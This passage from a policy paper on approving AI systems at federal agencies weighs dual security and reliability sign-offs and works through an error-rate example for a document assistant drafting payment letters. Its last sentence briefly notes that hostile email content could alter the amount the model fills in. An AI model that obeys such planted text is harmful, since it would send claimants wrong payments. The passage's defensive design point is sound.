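| A single risk decision | One person is accountable for the whole system | That person may lack the expertise, and approvals may take longer |

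Two signatures, one for security and one for reliability and bias, are probably the best choice for most systems that affect people. Agencies already do something similar for privacy. Under Circular A-130, the senior privacy official reviews the authorization package for a system with personal information before the authorizing official decides. At a civilian agency, the chief AI officer could sign for reliability and bias, since that official already handles waivers from OMB's safeguards. At the Defense Department, the commander or manager who will rely on the output could sign, with advice from the testers.

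Separate approvals are adequate when a wrong answer does little harm, as with a tool that searches published leaflets. A single decision makes more sense for autonomous weapons, because either an accident or an attack can kill people, and the department already has senior reviewers.

For the document assistant, the two officials would need to agree on which changes require both to sign again, and a new model version should always be one. Suppose tests on ordinary letters show that 3% of the assistant's drafts give the wrong payment amount. At 400 drafts a day, that is 12 wrong drafts, and if employees miss one in 20 of those, about three wrong letters go out in a five-day week. The chief AI officer might refuse to sign until software, rather than the model, fills in the amount from the claimant's record. The authorizing official should welcome that change, because it would also stop a hostile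 email from altering the amount.
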